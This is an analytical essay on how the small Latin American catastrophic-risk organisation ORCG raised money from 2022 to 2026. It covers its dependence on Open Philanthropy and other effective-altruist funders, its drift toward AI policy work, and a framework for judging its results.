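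The project fills a gap that the review had identified. An official learns little from reading that "cyberattack" is a category of AI risk. It would be more useful to know which steps of an attack current models can carry out and which still need a skilled person. Such information goes out of date within months, so a website that is kept up to date is a better format than the long reports ORCG wrote in 2023. The website's value depends on how the staff choose and weigh the evidence, which neither ORCG nor Open Philanthropy explained when they announced the project. ORCG presented a poster in 2024 on assessing AI risk with forecasts, so it may have planned to ask forecasters how likely each scenario was.

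The Explorer also has a strong competitor in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's free interactive tool, which shows risks, recorded incidents and governance documents side by side (*Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, April 2026). A small team cannot match its coverage, but could still offer better judgment by following a few catastrophic scenarios closely and telling officials plainly how strong the evidence is for each.

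It is not known how many officials use the Explorer. The two-year grant has ended, and it is unclear whether the site still belongs to ORCG or has become a separate project.

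## Raising the money

ORCG's largest known grant is the $212,510 that Open Philanthropy recommended for the AI Risk Explorer. It was meant to last two years, yet it was less than a third of what the founders had wanted for 2023 alone. The table lists the known requests and gifts by date.

| Date | Amount | Source | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Sought $733,000 | Any funder | All operations | 2023 |
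| By March 2023 | Received an unstated sum | Not stated | Staff and the food report | Three months |
| Spring 2023 | Received an unstated sum | Individual donors | Operations | Two months |
| Spring 2023 | Sought $186,000 | Grant programs and donors | Operations | Six months |
| August 2023 | Sought $87,000 | Funders and individuals | Salaries and operations | October 2023 to March 2024 |
| Second half of 2023 | Received $95,000 | Donors | Operations | Six months |
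| Second half of 2023 | Sought $30,000–80,000 per project | Donors | Further projects | Not stated |
| March 2024 | Received $110,000 | Open Philanthropy | AI policy in the EU and Latin America | Not stated |
| 2024 | Received an unstated sum | Longview Philanthropy | Work on the EU code of practice | Not stated |
| October 2024 | Received $212,510 | Open Philanthropy | AI Risk Explorer | Two years |
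| November 2024 | Sought 280,000–435,000 | Donors | Six projects outside AI | 2025 |
| April 2025 | Sought at least $55,000 | Effective-altruist funders | Three projects, mostly outside AI | Not stated |

The three gifts of known size total $417,510, which would have lasted less than seven months at the rate of spending the founders first had in mind.

### A budget that shrank by three-quarters

In December 2022, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales asked for $733,000 for its 2023 operations. It called the sum "additional", so it probably had a little money already. It gave no breakdown, but it was hiring its first staff and hoped to expand into three more countries.

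Early in 2023 Sevilla, then interim director, gave a much smaller figure on the EA Forum. The organization could operate until May, and each further $10,000 would fund another month. Divided among the seven people Sevilla and colleagues introduced in March, that is roughly $1,400 each a month, before any other costs. The organization did not publish salaries, and some of the seven may have worked part-time. The figure also leaves out a lot of free help from the founders, who had other jobs, and from ALLFED, which contributed its computer model to the first report. Anyone copying the team elsewhere would probably have to pay for both.

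By early May, individuals had donated enough to fund two more months, and the board extended the project accordingly. Minimal expenses were now $12,000 a month. The organization applied to several grant programs and set a new target of $186,000 for six months, or $31,000 a month, about half the original rate.

The large applications failed. In August the organization warned that it would wrap up its projects and pause work by the end of September unless it found more money. It asked for $87,000 to cover October through March, or $14,500 a month, about a quarter of the monthly target it had set under eight months earlier.

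Donors then gave $95,000, slightly more than the goal, which came to $15,800 a month. The organization planned to use the money to follow the EU's final talks on AI, stay in touch with officials in Argentina and finish its regional report, and it did all three.

It also proposed further projects costing $30,000 to $80,000 each. One was to persuade Uruguay and other members of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, to follow Argentina in planning for nuclear winter. Another would have examined what Latin America could learn about negotiating on AI from its part in the nuclear treaties. There is no sign that anyone funded the Uruguayan project, which may be why the later appeals did not include it.

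The short funding horizon probably did more harm than the low spending. Argentina took until April 2026 to approve the disaster plan that officials were drafting in 2023. In May 2023 the team could count on existing only until July, so it could hardly promise to attend a commission's meetings in the autumn. A funder guaranteeing $12,000 a month for three years would have spent $432,000, well below the original request for one year, and the staff could have stayed in contact with the same officials throughout.

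### The collapse of FTX

The founders asked for $733,000 at a bad time, about five weeks after FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had financed the FTX Future Fund, which made grants to reduce global catastrophic risks and improve humanity's long-term future. Such grants are often called longtermist.

The shock soon led Open Philanthropy, the other main funder, to temporarily stop most of its longtermist funding, according to its *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*. It would still honour existing commitments, help its core grantees avoid damaging disruption and consider urgent requests. Groups could still apply, but staff would not evaluate most new applications during the pause. This left organizations without an earlier grant in a much weaker position than existing grantees.

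Open Philanthropy also invited applications from groups that had lost FTX money and worked on biosecurity, AI risk or building the longtermist community. It did not guarantee them funding and intended to judge them by the same standard as other applicants. Still, many established groups suddenly needed new funding and had past results to show, while Riesgos Catastróficos Globales had a report on Spanish civil protection and an agreement with Madrid.

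There is no direct evidence that the collapse of FTX caused the failed applications of 2023. The organization did not say which programs had rejected it or why, and there is no sign that it had ever received FTX money or been counting on any. The bad news also came in August, nine months after the bankruptcy.

A cautious funder could have refused in any year because the team was new, most of its members had little background in catastrophic risk, and the founders could work on it only part-time. In its spring update, the organization admitted that it relied heavily on the board to check its work and that it had probably published some mistakes. It planned to involve more experts and write shorter reports. FTX's collapse very likely made fundraising harder for everyone in the field, but nobody outside the grant programs can tell whether it decided the outcome for this organization.

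### Finding a fiscal sponsor

The founders could have registered a charity in Spain or Colombia, but many likely donors were American. American private foundations generally have to make extra checks before giving to a foreign group without recognized charitable status, and individual American donors usually cannot deduct such gifts from their taxable income.

The organization solved this with the Players Philanthropy Fund, the Maryland trust that became its sponsor. Early in 2023 the sponsor was in place, but the team could not yet take donations through it, so anyone who wanted to give had to send an e-mail. By March there was a donation portal.

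Players Philanthropy Fund's *Fiscal Sponsorship* describes a service for more than 600 charitable projects in 35 countries. The trust handles their administration, finances and compliance with American tax law, and they can apply for grants under its charitable status. Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Players Philanthropy Fund* lists a fee of 6 per cent of deposits and a minimum annual budget of $30,000. Even with minimal expenses, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales spent several times that budget.

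The fee on $95,000 of donations would be $5,700, or about eleven days of running costs, which is good value compared with setting up a charity and paying an accountant. If the two Open Philanthropy grants also went through the trust, the fee on them would have been about $19,350, but ORCG may have received them another way. The arrangement was less useful to supporters in Spain and Latin America, who would probably get no tax relief at home for giving to an American trust.

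A sponsor can also speed up an application. EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update* explains that its Long-Term Future Fund and EA Infrastructure Fund were giving priority to registered charities in the United States and Britain after a pause in grantmaking. Individuals and other organizations could still apply but had to expect a longer wait, which could be as bad as a refusal for a team with two or three months of money.

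### Applying in English

The organization also had to present much of its work twice, because it wrote its reports mainly for officials who read Spanish, while most of its potential funders read English. It scheduled a talk on the food report in Spanish on 5 May 2023 and another in English three days later. It published summaries and appeals in English on the EA Forum.

Manifund offered a faster route than the large grant programs. Donors give money to the platform's registered charity and divide it among regrantors, who publish their reasons for each grant. Manifund expected most grants to begin with a conversation and take less than two weeks after that. Applicants could also post a project for anyone to fund.

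Riesgos Catastróficos Globales received detailed questions about its proposal. On Manifund, the regrantor Joel, who had doubts about the projects' impact, asked what the "95th percentile version" looked like. Effective altruists commonly use this phrase for a result that only one attempt in twenty would beat. The team replied that it hoped to get its main themes into the plans of the most promising countries, gain more partners and become financially stable. It did not say how many countries that meant or how much safer they would be.

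The English was clear, but the team had more trouble knowing what this kind of funder expects, which is usually a number or at least a concrete picture. "Three countries have a tested plan for feeding their people after a nuclear war" would have been a better answer, and the team knew enough to write it. Sevilla and García knew these conventions from their other jobs and could have helped, but they had little time.

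Another regrantor, the forecaster Nuño Sempere, had about $50,000 to award. He wrote on Manifund that he might give "a large chunk" of it to Riesgos Catastróficos Globales. He later wrote that he was still excited about the organization and had been waiting until the end of the year in case he found something better. He seems to have been explaining a grant, though the amount is unclear. His gifts through Manifund since 2023 total $40,550 across nine projects, so ORCG cannot have received more than that from him on the platform.

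There is no sign of a grant from EA Funds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (another important source of money for work on catastrophic risks) or the Global Challenges Foundation, which publicized ORCG's regional report. ORCG may have applied to any of them without mentioning it.

### Grants for work on AI

ORCG began receiving institutional money in 2024, and all the known grants were for AI work. In March, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $110,000 for policy research and science diplomacy in the EU and Latin America. If ORCG had been free to spend it on anything, the grant would have paid for the whole organization for about seven months at the previous six months' rate of spending.

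The AI Risk Explorer grant followed in October. Spread evenly over two years, it comes to about $8,900 a month, less than Sevilla's estimate for running the entire team in early 2023. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, lists the award. Open Philanthropy investigated projects and recommended grants, and Good Ventures supplied much of the money.

By then ORCG had a stronger record than when its applications failed, especially because of its work on the AI Act. Funders were also putting more money into AI safety, and in November 2024 ORCG described a funding boom in the field. Both changes probably helped it win the grants, but Open Philanthropy did not give its reasons on either grant page.

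The third institutional funder was Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors free of charge on where to give. It also runs a fund, once called the Longtermism Fund, that supports work on AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons. ORCG acknowledged that Longview supported its part in drafting the EU code of practice but did not state the amount. It is also unclear whether the money came from that fund or from a single donor Longview had advised.

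Longview depends partly on Open Philanthropy, ORCG's largest funder. *Longview Philanthropy*, Open Philanthropy's list of grants, includes $15,961,273 for general support in October 2024, the same month as the Explorer grant. Another general support grant was worth $4,020,258. These grants may have paid for Longview's own staff and may have no direct connection with the money it passed to ORCG, but they make the two funders less independent of each other.

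### Prices for everything else

By the end of 2024, ORCG had enough money for its AI work through 2025 but not for its work on other subjects. To try to raise the rest, it divided those subjects into projects and gave each a price range. The next table compares its November 2024 appeal with its April 2025 emergency call. Most of the amounts have no stated currency but are presumably in US dollars.

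| Project | November 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Mexican hospitals' response to COVID-19 | 25,000–40,000 | – |
| Paper on training for the Biological Weapons Convention | 35,000–60,000 | – |
| Pandemic preparation under the North American trade agreement | 25,000–40,000 | – |
| Food supply in Brazil after a loss of sunlight | 40,000–60,000 | 50,000–85,000 |
| Tabletop exercise in Argentina | 55,000–85,000 | – |
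| Applying the OECD framework on emerging risks | 100,000–150,000 | 60,000–250,000 |
| Biosecurity workshop in Mexico | – | 38,000–78,000 |
| Total | 280,000–435,000 | 148,000–413,000 |

The hospital review was among the cheapest projects. ORCG would work with Mexico's social security institute to update hospital protocols and training materials. CBIN, which manages the institute's laboratories and clinics in northeastern Mexico, supported the idea. The project is probably closer to ordinary health policy than most catastrophe funders like, but hospitals could use the results whether or not the next pandemic was a global disaster.

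The paper for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, would have used the survey of biosafety professionals. The trade project would have extended an article on how the agreement among Mexico, the United States and Canada could help Mexico prepare for a pandemic. Both were sensible ways to build on research ORCG had already done. The Argentine exercise would also have built on earlier work, as ORCG listed a workshop with a tabletop exercise on Argentina's food supply among its 2024 events. With the new money, ORCG would have brought in Argentine decision-makers.

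Selling projects one at a time suits donors who care about a particular danger. It doesn't reliably pay for an operations manager or for the months between projects unless each price includes a share of those costs, and ORCG did not say whether its prices did. The price ranges were also very wide. In April 2025 the most expensive version of the OECD project cost more than four times as much as the cheapest. A larger gift would presumably have let the project reach more countries, but a donor could not tell how many.

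ORCG made two arguments to funders who were mainly interested in AI. In November it praised the boom in AI-safety funding but warned that funding for other dangers could fall behind. In April it argued that rapid progress in AI made those dangers worse by raising tensions between countries, weakening nuclear deterrence and making biological weapons easier to design. The second argument suited these funders better, because anyone worried about an AI-designed pathogen has a reason to want laboratories and hospitals ready for it.

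Meanwhile, the wider funding market was shifting toward AI. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* announces that the fund's managers have replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund. The new fund's name alone suggests that a project on volcanic winter would have little chance of getting a grant.

### The emergency call and the end of the two-year grant

On 30 April 2025 ORCG gave funders a month to provide at least $55,000, to find out whether there was enough demand to continue its work outside AI. It also asked readers to suggest other funders. The minimum would have covered the cheapest version of either the Brazilian project or the Mexican workshop, but not both, and was $5,000 short of the lowest price for the OECD work. All three together would have cost at least $148,000.

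ORCG does not seem to have announced the result. *Roberto Tinoco*, a GreaterWrong page listing the posts of one of the signatories, shows 69 points for the call, no comments and no later post. The lack of news is only weak evidence of failure, since the call invited donors to write privately and the August 2023 appeal had received only 39 points before the $95,000 came in. But if ORCG had reached the minimum, it would have had good reason to thank its donors publicly and describe what they had paid for. There is also no sign of the Brazilian campaign or the Mexican workshop, so the call most likely fell short, or raised too little to start them.

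The Explorer grant was probably due to end in October 2026. There is no sign so far that it has been renewed or that another funder has taken over, but one could still appear, because foundations often list grants months after making them.

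## Depending on a few foreign funders

An organization depends on a funder if losing that funder would force it to shrink, change its work or close. Three figures help measure this: the share of income from the largest source, the share restricted to particular uses, and how many months the organization could keep working if the largest source stopped. A nonprofit with 20 equal donors, no restrictions and a year's reserves would be safe by all three measures. ORCG does not seem to have published accounts, so its figures have to be taken from its appeals and its funders' grant lists.

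### Largest source, restrictions and months left

Open Philanthropy is ORCG's largest known funder. Its two grants total $322,510, or 77 per cent of the $417,510 in gifts of known size. Its true share is lower, because Longview and some individuals also gave money, but ORCG did not state the amounts. Those gifts would have to total more than $227,510 for Open Philanthropy's share to fall below half.

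Longview's grant was probably smaller than that. In 2024, Longview Philanthropy announced $733,000 from its public fund for six European civil-society groups working on the AI Act, an average of about $122,000 each. The announcement does not name the groups. If ORCG was one of them and the money was split equally, Open Philanthropy's share falls to about 60 per cent.

Even that figure overstates how varied ORCG's income was, because Open Philanthropy also supports Longview. EA Funds, which ORCG might have turned to next, acknowledged in 2023 that it had received money from Open Philanthropy and that the two had shared staff. The chairs of two of its funds had taken jobs at Open Philanthropy and planned to step down as chairs, as part of an effort to separate the two organizations.

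Restricted grants make up 77 per cent of the gifts of known size, because both Open Philanthropy grants were for AI. The larger was for a single website. Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI policy work* describes the smaller in broader terms, which left the staff more choice. Counting Longview's money, which was for the EU code of practice, would raise the restricted share, while counting the gifts of unstated size from individuals would lower it. The $95,000 that donors gave in 2023 seems to be the only large sum ORCG could spend as it liked.

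ORCG had little money in reserve in 2023. It had enough for three months in March and about two in August, before the $95,000 covered six more. ORCG reported that by the end of 2024 it had about twelve months of funding for AI but too little for most of its planned work on other subjects. Spread over two years, the Explorer grant would have covered only a little over half of ORCG's running costs at their late 2023 level, even if ORCG could have spent it on anything.

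Nobody outside ORCG can do this calculation for today. The Explorer grant has presumably ended, and ORCG's reserves, current spending and any later gifts are unknown.

### What resource dependence theory predicts

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik developed the standard account of this problem, resource dependence theory, in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). An organization needs things it cannot produce, such as money, and whoever controls them gains power over it. This power is greatest when the resource is essential, the supplier can freely decide who gets it, and there are few other suppliers. A small nonprofit living on grants usually meets all three conditions. The theory predicts that it will move towards work its funder likes and describe its other work in the funder's terms. It should also try to reduce its dependence by finding other funders.

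By April 2025, ORCG was justifying its work on food and pandemics partly in terms of AI and was also looking for other funders.

The Observatorio had faced a milder form of this pressure in 2023, before it had any known institutional funder. When the regrantor Joel asked what would change if training people became the main goal, the team replied on Manifund that it could set up mentorship programs, university talks and workshops, and mentioned an essay contest that had already turned up promising people. It added that it was unclear whether such work should take priority, and that it would consider seeking extra money for it. This was a sensible reply because the team offered a possible donor something new without dropping its existing projects.

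### Whether the money changed the mission

In December 2022, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales ranked its priorities as food, disease and AI, in that order, and its first funding went to work on food. From 2024, its known institutional funders paid only for work on AI. This change could give the impression that the funders reversed its priorities.

The organization's publications don't fit this explanation very well. The table counts the reports, papers, policy documents, articles and research notes in the 2023 recap by Torres and colleagues and the 2024 recap by ORCG. It leaves out videos, infographics and work listed as collaborations.

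| Subject | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 8 | 8 |
| Food after a loss of sunlight | 3 | 2 |
| Disease and biosafety | 2 | 5 |
| Risk management and general | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 16 |

AI made up half of the list in both years. The count is crude, since a short note counts as much as a long report and three journal articles appear in both columns. It also leaves out the hours staff spent in meetings on the code of practice. Still, AI had become the largest subject by 2023, when private donors funded the whole organization, and AI's share of publications did not grow the year the AI grants arrived.

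There are good reasons to think the staff chose this themselves. Spain's presidency of the EU Council gave them a rare opportunity, and ORCG says in its theory of change that adapting to new opportunities had been fundamental in its early months. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Bas had named AI governance as his main interest when he joined as an intern, and Sevilla ran an institute that studies AI. AI was also advancing quickly, so a team that regularly reviewed its priorities had reason to spend more time on it.

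The staff may also have written about AI in 2023 because they knew which subjects attracted large grants. Their publications don't show whether this was a motive. But only one of the three things they did with the unrestricted $95,000 was mainly about AI, and a team mainly seeking AI grants would probably have spent more of the money on AI.

The funders' influence is much clearer from 2025. In November 2024 ORCG said its approach was balanced and neglected no critical risk. By April 2025 it was asking whether there was "enough demand from funders" to continue its other lines of work. That is an unusually frank statement that donors would decide what it worked on. The staff wrote two appeals for the food and pandemic work, so they are unlikely to have simply lost interest in it.

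ORCG most likely took up AI on its own initiative and then lost most of its other work because nobody funded it. The team had too many subjects and was overdue to drop some, but the available grants supported only AI. If the team had deliberately chosen what to keep, it would probably have kept risk management too, because the OECD project built on contacts the staff already had.

### The dispute over donor influence

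ORCG's dependence on a few foreign funders is a small example of a wider concern about the study of existential risk. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that a narrow group of researchers with similar values had too much influence over the field, and that it relied on a few wealthy donors who shared those values. They wanted more varied methods and more democratic ways of deciding which risks matter. They also reported that people around them had worried that publishing the paper would cost them and their institutions funding.

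They worry about self-censorship as well as orders from donors. Researchers who expect to apply for a grant may avoid certain subjects without being asked to, and nobody can count the papers they don't write. A field with one or two main funders is more exposed to this than one with 30, because an applicant who offends one funder has few others to apply to.

Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* describes catastrophic risks as highly neglected relative to their danger. It argues that donors who care about how many people they help should often try to reduce dangers that threaten billions. This argument relies on expected benefit, which treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives as equal to certainly saving a thousand. By 2025 this program alone had made more than 1,310 grants worth over $500 million, with a special focus on biosecurity and AI.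 The people it hopes to support include critics as well as partners and grantees.

Open Philanthropy's position is weaker when it comes to the probabilities that expected-benefit reasoning needs. In an earlier explanation of its interest in these risks, it wrote that it knew of no reliable estimates of their overall size. It thought natural catastrophes such as large eruptions and asteroid impacts were probably unlikely, and guessed, "with very limited confidence", that new technology was considerably more dangerous. These guesses are reasonable, but a large part of the critics' case is that with so little evidence, the result depends heavily on who is guessing.

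The funders' argument about neglect is stronger than their critics', at least for ORCG. Its large funding applications failed in 2023, and no government, bank or local foundation is known to have offered money instead. Without Open Philanthropy's funding, ORCG would most likely have had to close or become a volunteer project, leaving the field with one fewer Spanish-speaking organisation. The critics' point about control is still fair, because the same money could have come with fewer restrictions.

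There is little sign that ORCG kept quiet to please its funders. It warned publicly about the AI funding boom only a month after winning the Explorer grant, and in 2023 Ulloa had attended a workshop in Oxford called "Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies". But ORCG was not a fierce critic, and its posts would not reveal self-censorship.

Longview, one of the funders, largely shares the concern about independence. It wrote in its announcement that groups helping to draft the code of practice should have a variety of funders so that they "remain credibly independent from any single interest group". This matters in dealing with governments. If an official in Madrid or Bogotá asks who pays for ORCG's advice on AI, the answer will mainly be a foundation built on an American technology fortune. The official may not mind, but a lobbyist opposing that advice would bring it up.

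### Other grants from the same funder

The closest comparison is a global research program on catastrophic risks from AI, hosted by ITAM in Mexico City. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $390,155 for the program to Ángela Aristizábal, one of ORCG's early advisers. The grant was about a fifth larger than ORCG's two grants from Open Philanthropy combined.

The ITAM program had a university's backing, so it did not need to set up a legal entity or build a reputation from nothing. It also trained researchers, which is the main kind of work that Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team funds. That team made the ITAM grant, while ORCG's two grants came from the AI risk team. ORCG's mix of work on disaster plans, food and laboratories was harder to match to a team, because part of it fell outside both teams' areas.

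The larger grant, of almost $400,000, probably funded the AI Futures Fellowship, which Neto lists among the region's training programs that have closed. Neto does not say that money was the reason, and the fellowship may simply have ended as planned. Still, the grant and a respected host were evidently not enough to establish a lasting institution.

Carreras con Impacto is a similar case. In 2023, the EA Infrastructure Fund gave Malagón $26,125 for a six-month online version, in addition to Open Philanthropy's planning grant. So in Latin America, these funders have paid mostly for training people and for work on AI. None of their known grants was for getting a government there to prepare for a loss of sunlight.

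British policy groups have had better terms than ORCG. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* records a grant of £4 million (about $5.1 million) in August 2024 to a think tank that works on AI and biosecurity. The money was for general support over three years, so the think tank could decide how to use it. The grant was worth roughly 16 times as much per year as the Explorer grant that ORCG received two months later. Open Philanthropy also promised to match what the centre raised from others, up to a limit, which gave it a reason to find more donors.

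The British centre was older and more established, so giving it unrestricted money was less risky. Even so, the grant shows that the restrictions on ORCG's funding were a choice. A small matching grant for ORCG's general costs, perhaps $50,000, would have tested whether other donors wanted its non-AI work, at much less risk to the funder.

### Funders' priorities in 2025 and 2026

Most recent changes have made it harder to raise money for ORCG's other subjects. The Transformative AI Fund launched in August 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*. EA Funds announced that the fund will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI, because its staff see fewer opportunities elsewhere and have little expertise in those fields. A study of how AI could make a nuclear war more likely might still qualify.

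The fund's predecessor, the Long Term Future Fund, closed because its managers were stepping back and donors had trusted them personally to choose the grants, according to its *Closing the LTFF*. The managers had not stopped caring about other risks, but the effect on a group like ORCG is much the same as if they had. The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, many of them to small and speculative projects.

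Longview Philanthropy's public fund is closing too. Longview explains in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that a public fund covering several causes takes sustained attention, and that it is better at advising major donors. The fund had granted more than $3.5 million since 2022. Longview recommends a Giving What We Can fund to donors who want to support the same causes, but has not evaluated it in depth.

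Longview reported in 2024 that philanthropic funding for nuclear policy had fallen by half, to under $40 million a year worldwide. ORCG sought some of this shrinking funding for its work on nuclear winter, competing with groups that were trying to prevent nuclear war.

The best remaining prospect may be Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. In October 2026 it made three grants totaling $250,000, all related to nuclear risk. One continues a series of talks on AI and nuclear weapons that includes tabletop exercises. Another pays for American, Chinese and Russian experts to work through how a conflict in space could escalate. Each grant was for $70,000 to $100,000, close to the $55,000 to $85,000 that ORCG had wanted for its Argentine exercise. The fund looks for gaps that other donors leave and for counterfactual impact, meaning what a grant changes compared with what would have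 happened without it. Its recent grants are mostly about preventing war between great powers, so ORCG would have to persuade it that preparing to feed the survivors is also a good investment.

More funding may become available. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that fortunes made in AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending. EA Funds expects much of the early money to go to managing the arrival of powerful AI, and thinks the field will then be short of organizations able to use it. Coefficient Giving is already spending faster. It raised its 2026 commitment to the global-health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, largely because it expects Good Ventures and others to give more in future. That money will not reach ORCG, but the increase shows how quickly one funder can change a whole field's funding.

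The new AI fund's terms are fairly good for ORCG. It plans to give grants mostly below $150,000, accepts existing organizations with new projects and aims to answer applicants quickly. But it started with only about $1 million, and a grant would make ORCG rely even more on money for AI.

### Other sources of income

ORCG's appeals and recaps do not mention any grant from a public research agency, an EU program, a development bank or a Latin American foundation. It may have applied to some of these funders without saying so.

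Public research money usually goes to universities and recognized research centres, and ORCG is neither. Its easiest route would be as a junior partner of a university it already knows, such as UNAM. The EU's main research program, Horizon Europe, generally requires at least three organizations from three different countries to apply together, and the decision takes months, which was too long for ORCG in 2023. The end of 2024, when it had twelve months of AI funding, would have been a better time to try, though a project run through an American trust might have had trouble qualifying.

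Development banks such as the Inter-American Development Bank finance disaster planning in the region, mainly through governments. A small organization would normally be hired as a consultant once a ministry had asked for the work. ORCG had useful contacts for this, since in 2023 it dealt with the regional offices of two United Nations bodies, one for disaster risk and one for Latin America's economy. But banks respond to what governments request, and few finance ministries are likely to request a study of nuclear winter. A project on disease detection or hospital protocols would have a better chance.

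Latin American foundations could give ORCG local backing, which foreign funders cannot. Many of them pay for schools, clinics and other services with visible results, so ORCG would probably have to start with its most ordinary projects, most obviously the review of Mexican hospitals' response to COVID-19.

European foundations have more money for ORCG's existing specialty. The European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations* describes grants that average about €129,000. One grant gave €120,000 to the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, partly to monitor how the AI Act is carried out. ORCG could do similar work in Spain. Such a grant would reduce its reliance on American money but not its dependence on AI.

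Small donors have the best record, because they kept the team going through 2023 and let it choose its own work. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that 2,171 people gave $1.5 million to its public fund in 2025, or about $690 each. At that average, ORCG would need about 275 donors a year to pay its running costs of late 2023. That is a lot for an organization whose appeals in English drew a few dozen votes, and ORCG would also have to compete with better-known charities.

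Its 2023 money may also have come from only a few "individuals". Sempere was an unusually good match because he included longtermist work outside AI among his possible grants on Manifund, but all his gifts on the platform combined would have funded the team for less than three months.

Governments could pay for some of the work. The EU's AI office has put work out to tender, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter, and a group that had followed the code of practice could bid, most realistically as a partner of a larger one. But paid work also compromises independence. A consultant to the Spanish AI supervisor would find it awkward to publish a report criticizing the supervisor's performance.

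The OECD project would have been a good place to start. If the four governments had equally split the price ORCG quoted to donors in April 2025, each would have paid $15,000 to $62,500, and many government offices could find the lower amount. Even one partial payment would have helped ORCG persuade donors, because a ministry that spends its own money on a workshop probably intends to use it.

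## Judging what a small regional organization achieves

A payment from a ministry would also have been unusually good evidence that ORCG's work was useful. Without one, donors have to judge the organization mostly by what it reports about itself. This is normal for small policy groups, and it makes how donors judge them more important.

A sensible way to start is to place each result on one of five levels.

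| Level | What happened | Good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | Staff finished a report or article | The text, and review by outside specialists |
| Contact with officials | An official met the staff or read their work | The official's own words |
| Text adopted | A government put a proposal into a plan or law | The public document, and drafts that show who suggested what |
| Capacity built | People can do something they could not do before | Their later jobs, or how they perform in an exercise |
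| Risk reduced | Fewer people would die in a catastrophe | Food stocks, tested procedures, faster detection of disease |

A project doesn't have to pass through every level. For example, a workshop can build capacity without changing any law, and a government can adopt a text that nobody uses.

The evaluator then asks who reports each result and looks for a person or document outside the organization that confirms it. The next step is to estimate the result's counterfactual impact. Cost is worth calculating only after that, because even a cheap result wastes money if it would have happened anyway. Someone also has to check the results again a few years later. In August 2023 an evaluator might well have credited the team with a section in Argentina's next disaster plan, but the plan the government approved in 2026 has no such section.

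### ORCG's results on the five levels

In the next table, evidence is strong if outsiders can check the result or the other party confirms it, moderate if they can confirm only part of it, and weak if the important part of the claim comes only from ORCG.

| Level | Result | Source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | Journal articles on Argentina's food supply and on classifying AI risks | The published articles | Strong |
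| Publications | Biosafety survey in nine countries | ORCG's summary, without the number of respondents | Weak |
| Contact | Executive secretary of Argentina's risk-management system | Her prologue to the food report | Strong |
| Contact | Spanish member of the European Parliament | His foreword to the AI report | Strong |
| Contact | Four OECD delegations | ORCG | Weak |
| Text adopted | Chapter in an Argentine commission's working manual | ORCG | Weak |
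| Text adopted | Proposals in the EU's AI Act | The law is public, but only ORCG links it to its own papers | Weak |
| Capacity built | An intern became head of AI policy | ORCG's posts and an outside award | Moderate |
| Risk reduced | None measured | – | None |

Four of the eight results, including both cases of adopted text, depend on ORCG's own account. The team has been fairly reliable about its contacts, but less so about what they would lead to. In 2023 Jorge Torres told a forum reader that the team had presented the food report three times and was in touch with the head of Argentina's risk-management secretariat, who was interested in including the subject in future plans. Silvia La Ruffa's prologue supports his account.

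Torres and colleagues list the Argentine chapter as a "chapter proposal" that came out as an internal government document, which makes it hard to check. Anyone can ask for such documents under Argentina's freedom-of-information law, so a funder could try to settle the matter with a single request.

A similar question remains open about the European work. The team told the regrantor Joel on Manifund that it had a connection with an expert who would oversee discussions on foundation models in September 2023, during Spain's presidency of the EU Council. If so, this was probably its most valuable contact in the negotiation. The team did not name the expert, and no public statement from the Spanish side confirms that the connection had any effect. A short statement from the expert, even years later, would support ORCG's claim better than another retrospective.

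Some later claims are vaguer. In its final report on the Manifund project, ORCG wrote that it was working to get a policy brief on farming without sunlight into the plans of "various South American governments", without naming any. In the press coverage listed in the same document, ORCG's own staff wrote the opinion article in the Spanish newspaper El País, while journalists at El Heraldo wrote about the regional report. The El Heraldo coverage is better evidence of outside interest, though we can't learn much about governments from either.

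Risk reduction is the hardest level to reach and to measure. When researchers improved houses in the Guatemalan village of La Brea, they could count the insects before and after. Evaluators can't make that comparison for a nuclear winter, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as whether officials in an exercise order cattle slaughtered early enough to save the grain.

Even specialists have little evidence for judging whether this kind of work reduces risk. The news article *Adapt Research Ltd Maps Global Catastrophic Risk Gaps in 152 Papers* (2026) describes a literature review that found major gaps in the evidence on resilience, in policy planning and in how to choose between competing measures. It would be unfair to expect ORCG to prove a reduction in risk when the whole field struggles to do so, but donors should treat any claim that a report or workshop "lowers catastrophic risk"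 as a hope rather than a proven result.

### What each publication cost

Publications are the easiest results to put a price on. Torres and colleagues list 15 reports, articles, policy documents and collaborations for the nine months to December 2023, not counting web articles, videos and infographics. At $10,000 to $16,000 a month, the team spent $90,000 to $144,000 in that time, or roughly $6,000 to $10,000 per item.

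This slightly understates the cost of the work, because several items came out of the same research. The food study produced a report, a journal article and the Argentine chapter, and work on the AI Act produced a position paper, a technical note and another article. Partners took part in four other items, including three responses to United Nations policy briefs with the Simon Institute, which works on long-term governance. Excluding those four and grouping the rest by subject leaves seven pieces of research, which cost $13,000 to $21,000 each.

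The founders' unpaid time would add to this. If each gave one day a week, together they gave 78 days over the nine months. At an assumed $400 a day, that time was worth about $31,000, or about $4,500 more for each of the seven. The team also used ALLFED's computer model for free, and building one would have cost far more than the report.

Even with these additions the work was inexpensive, and specialized journals accepted three of the articles. The August 2023 appeal described the team's output as unusually high for a new organization, which seems fair. But cost per publication is a poor measure of what the team achieved, because splitting each report in two would have halved it, and a single meeting with the right official might have been worth more than any of the reports.

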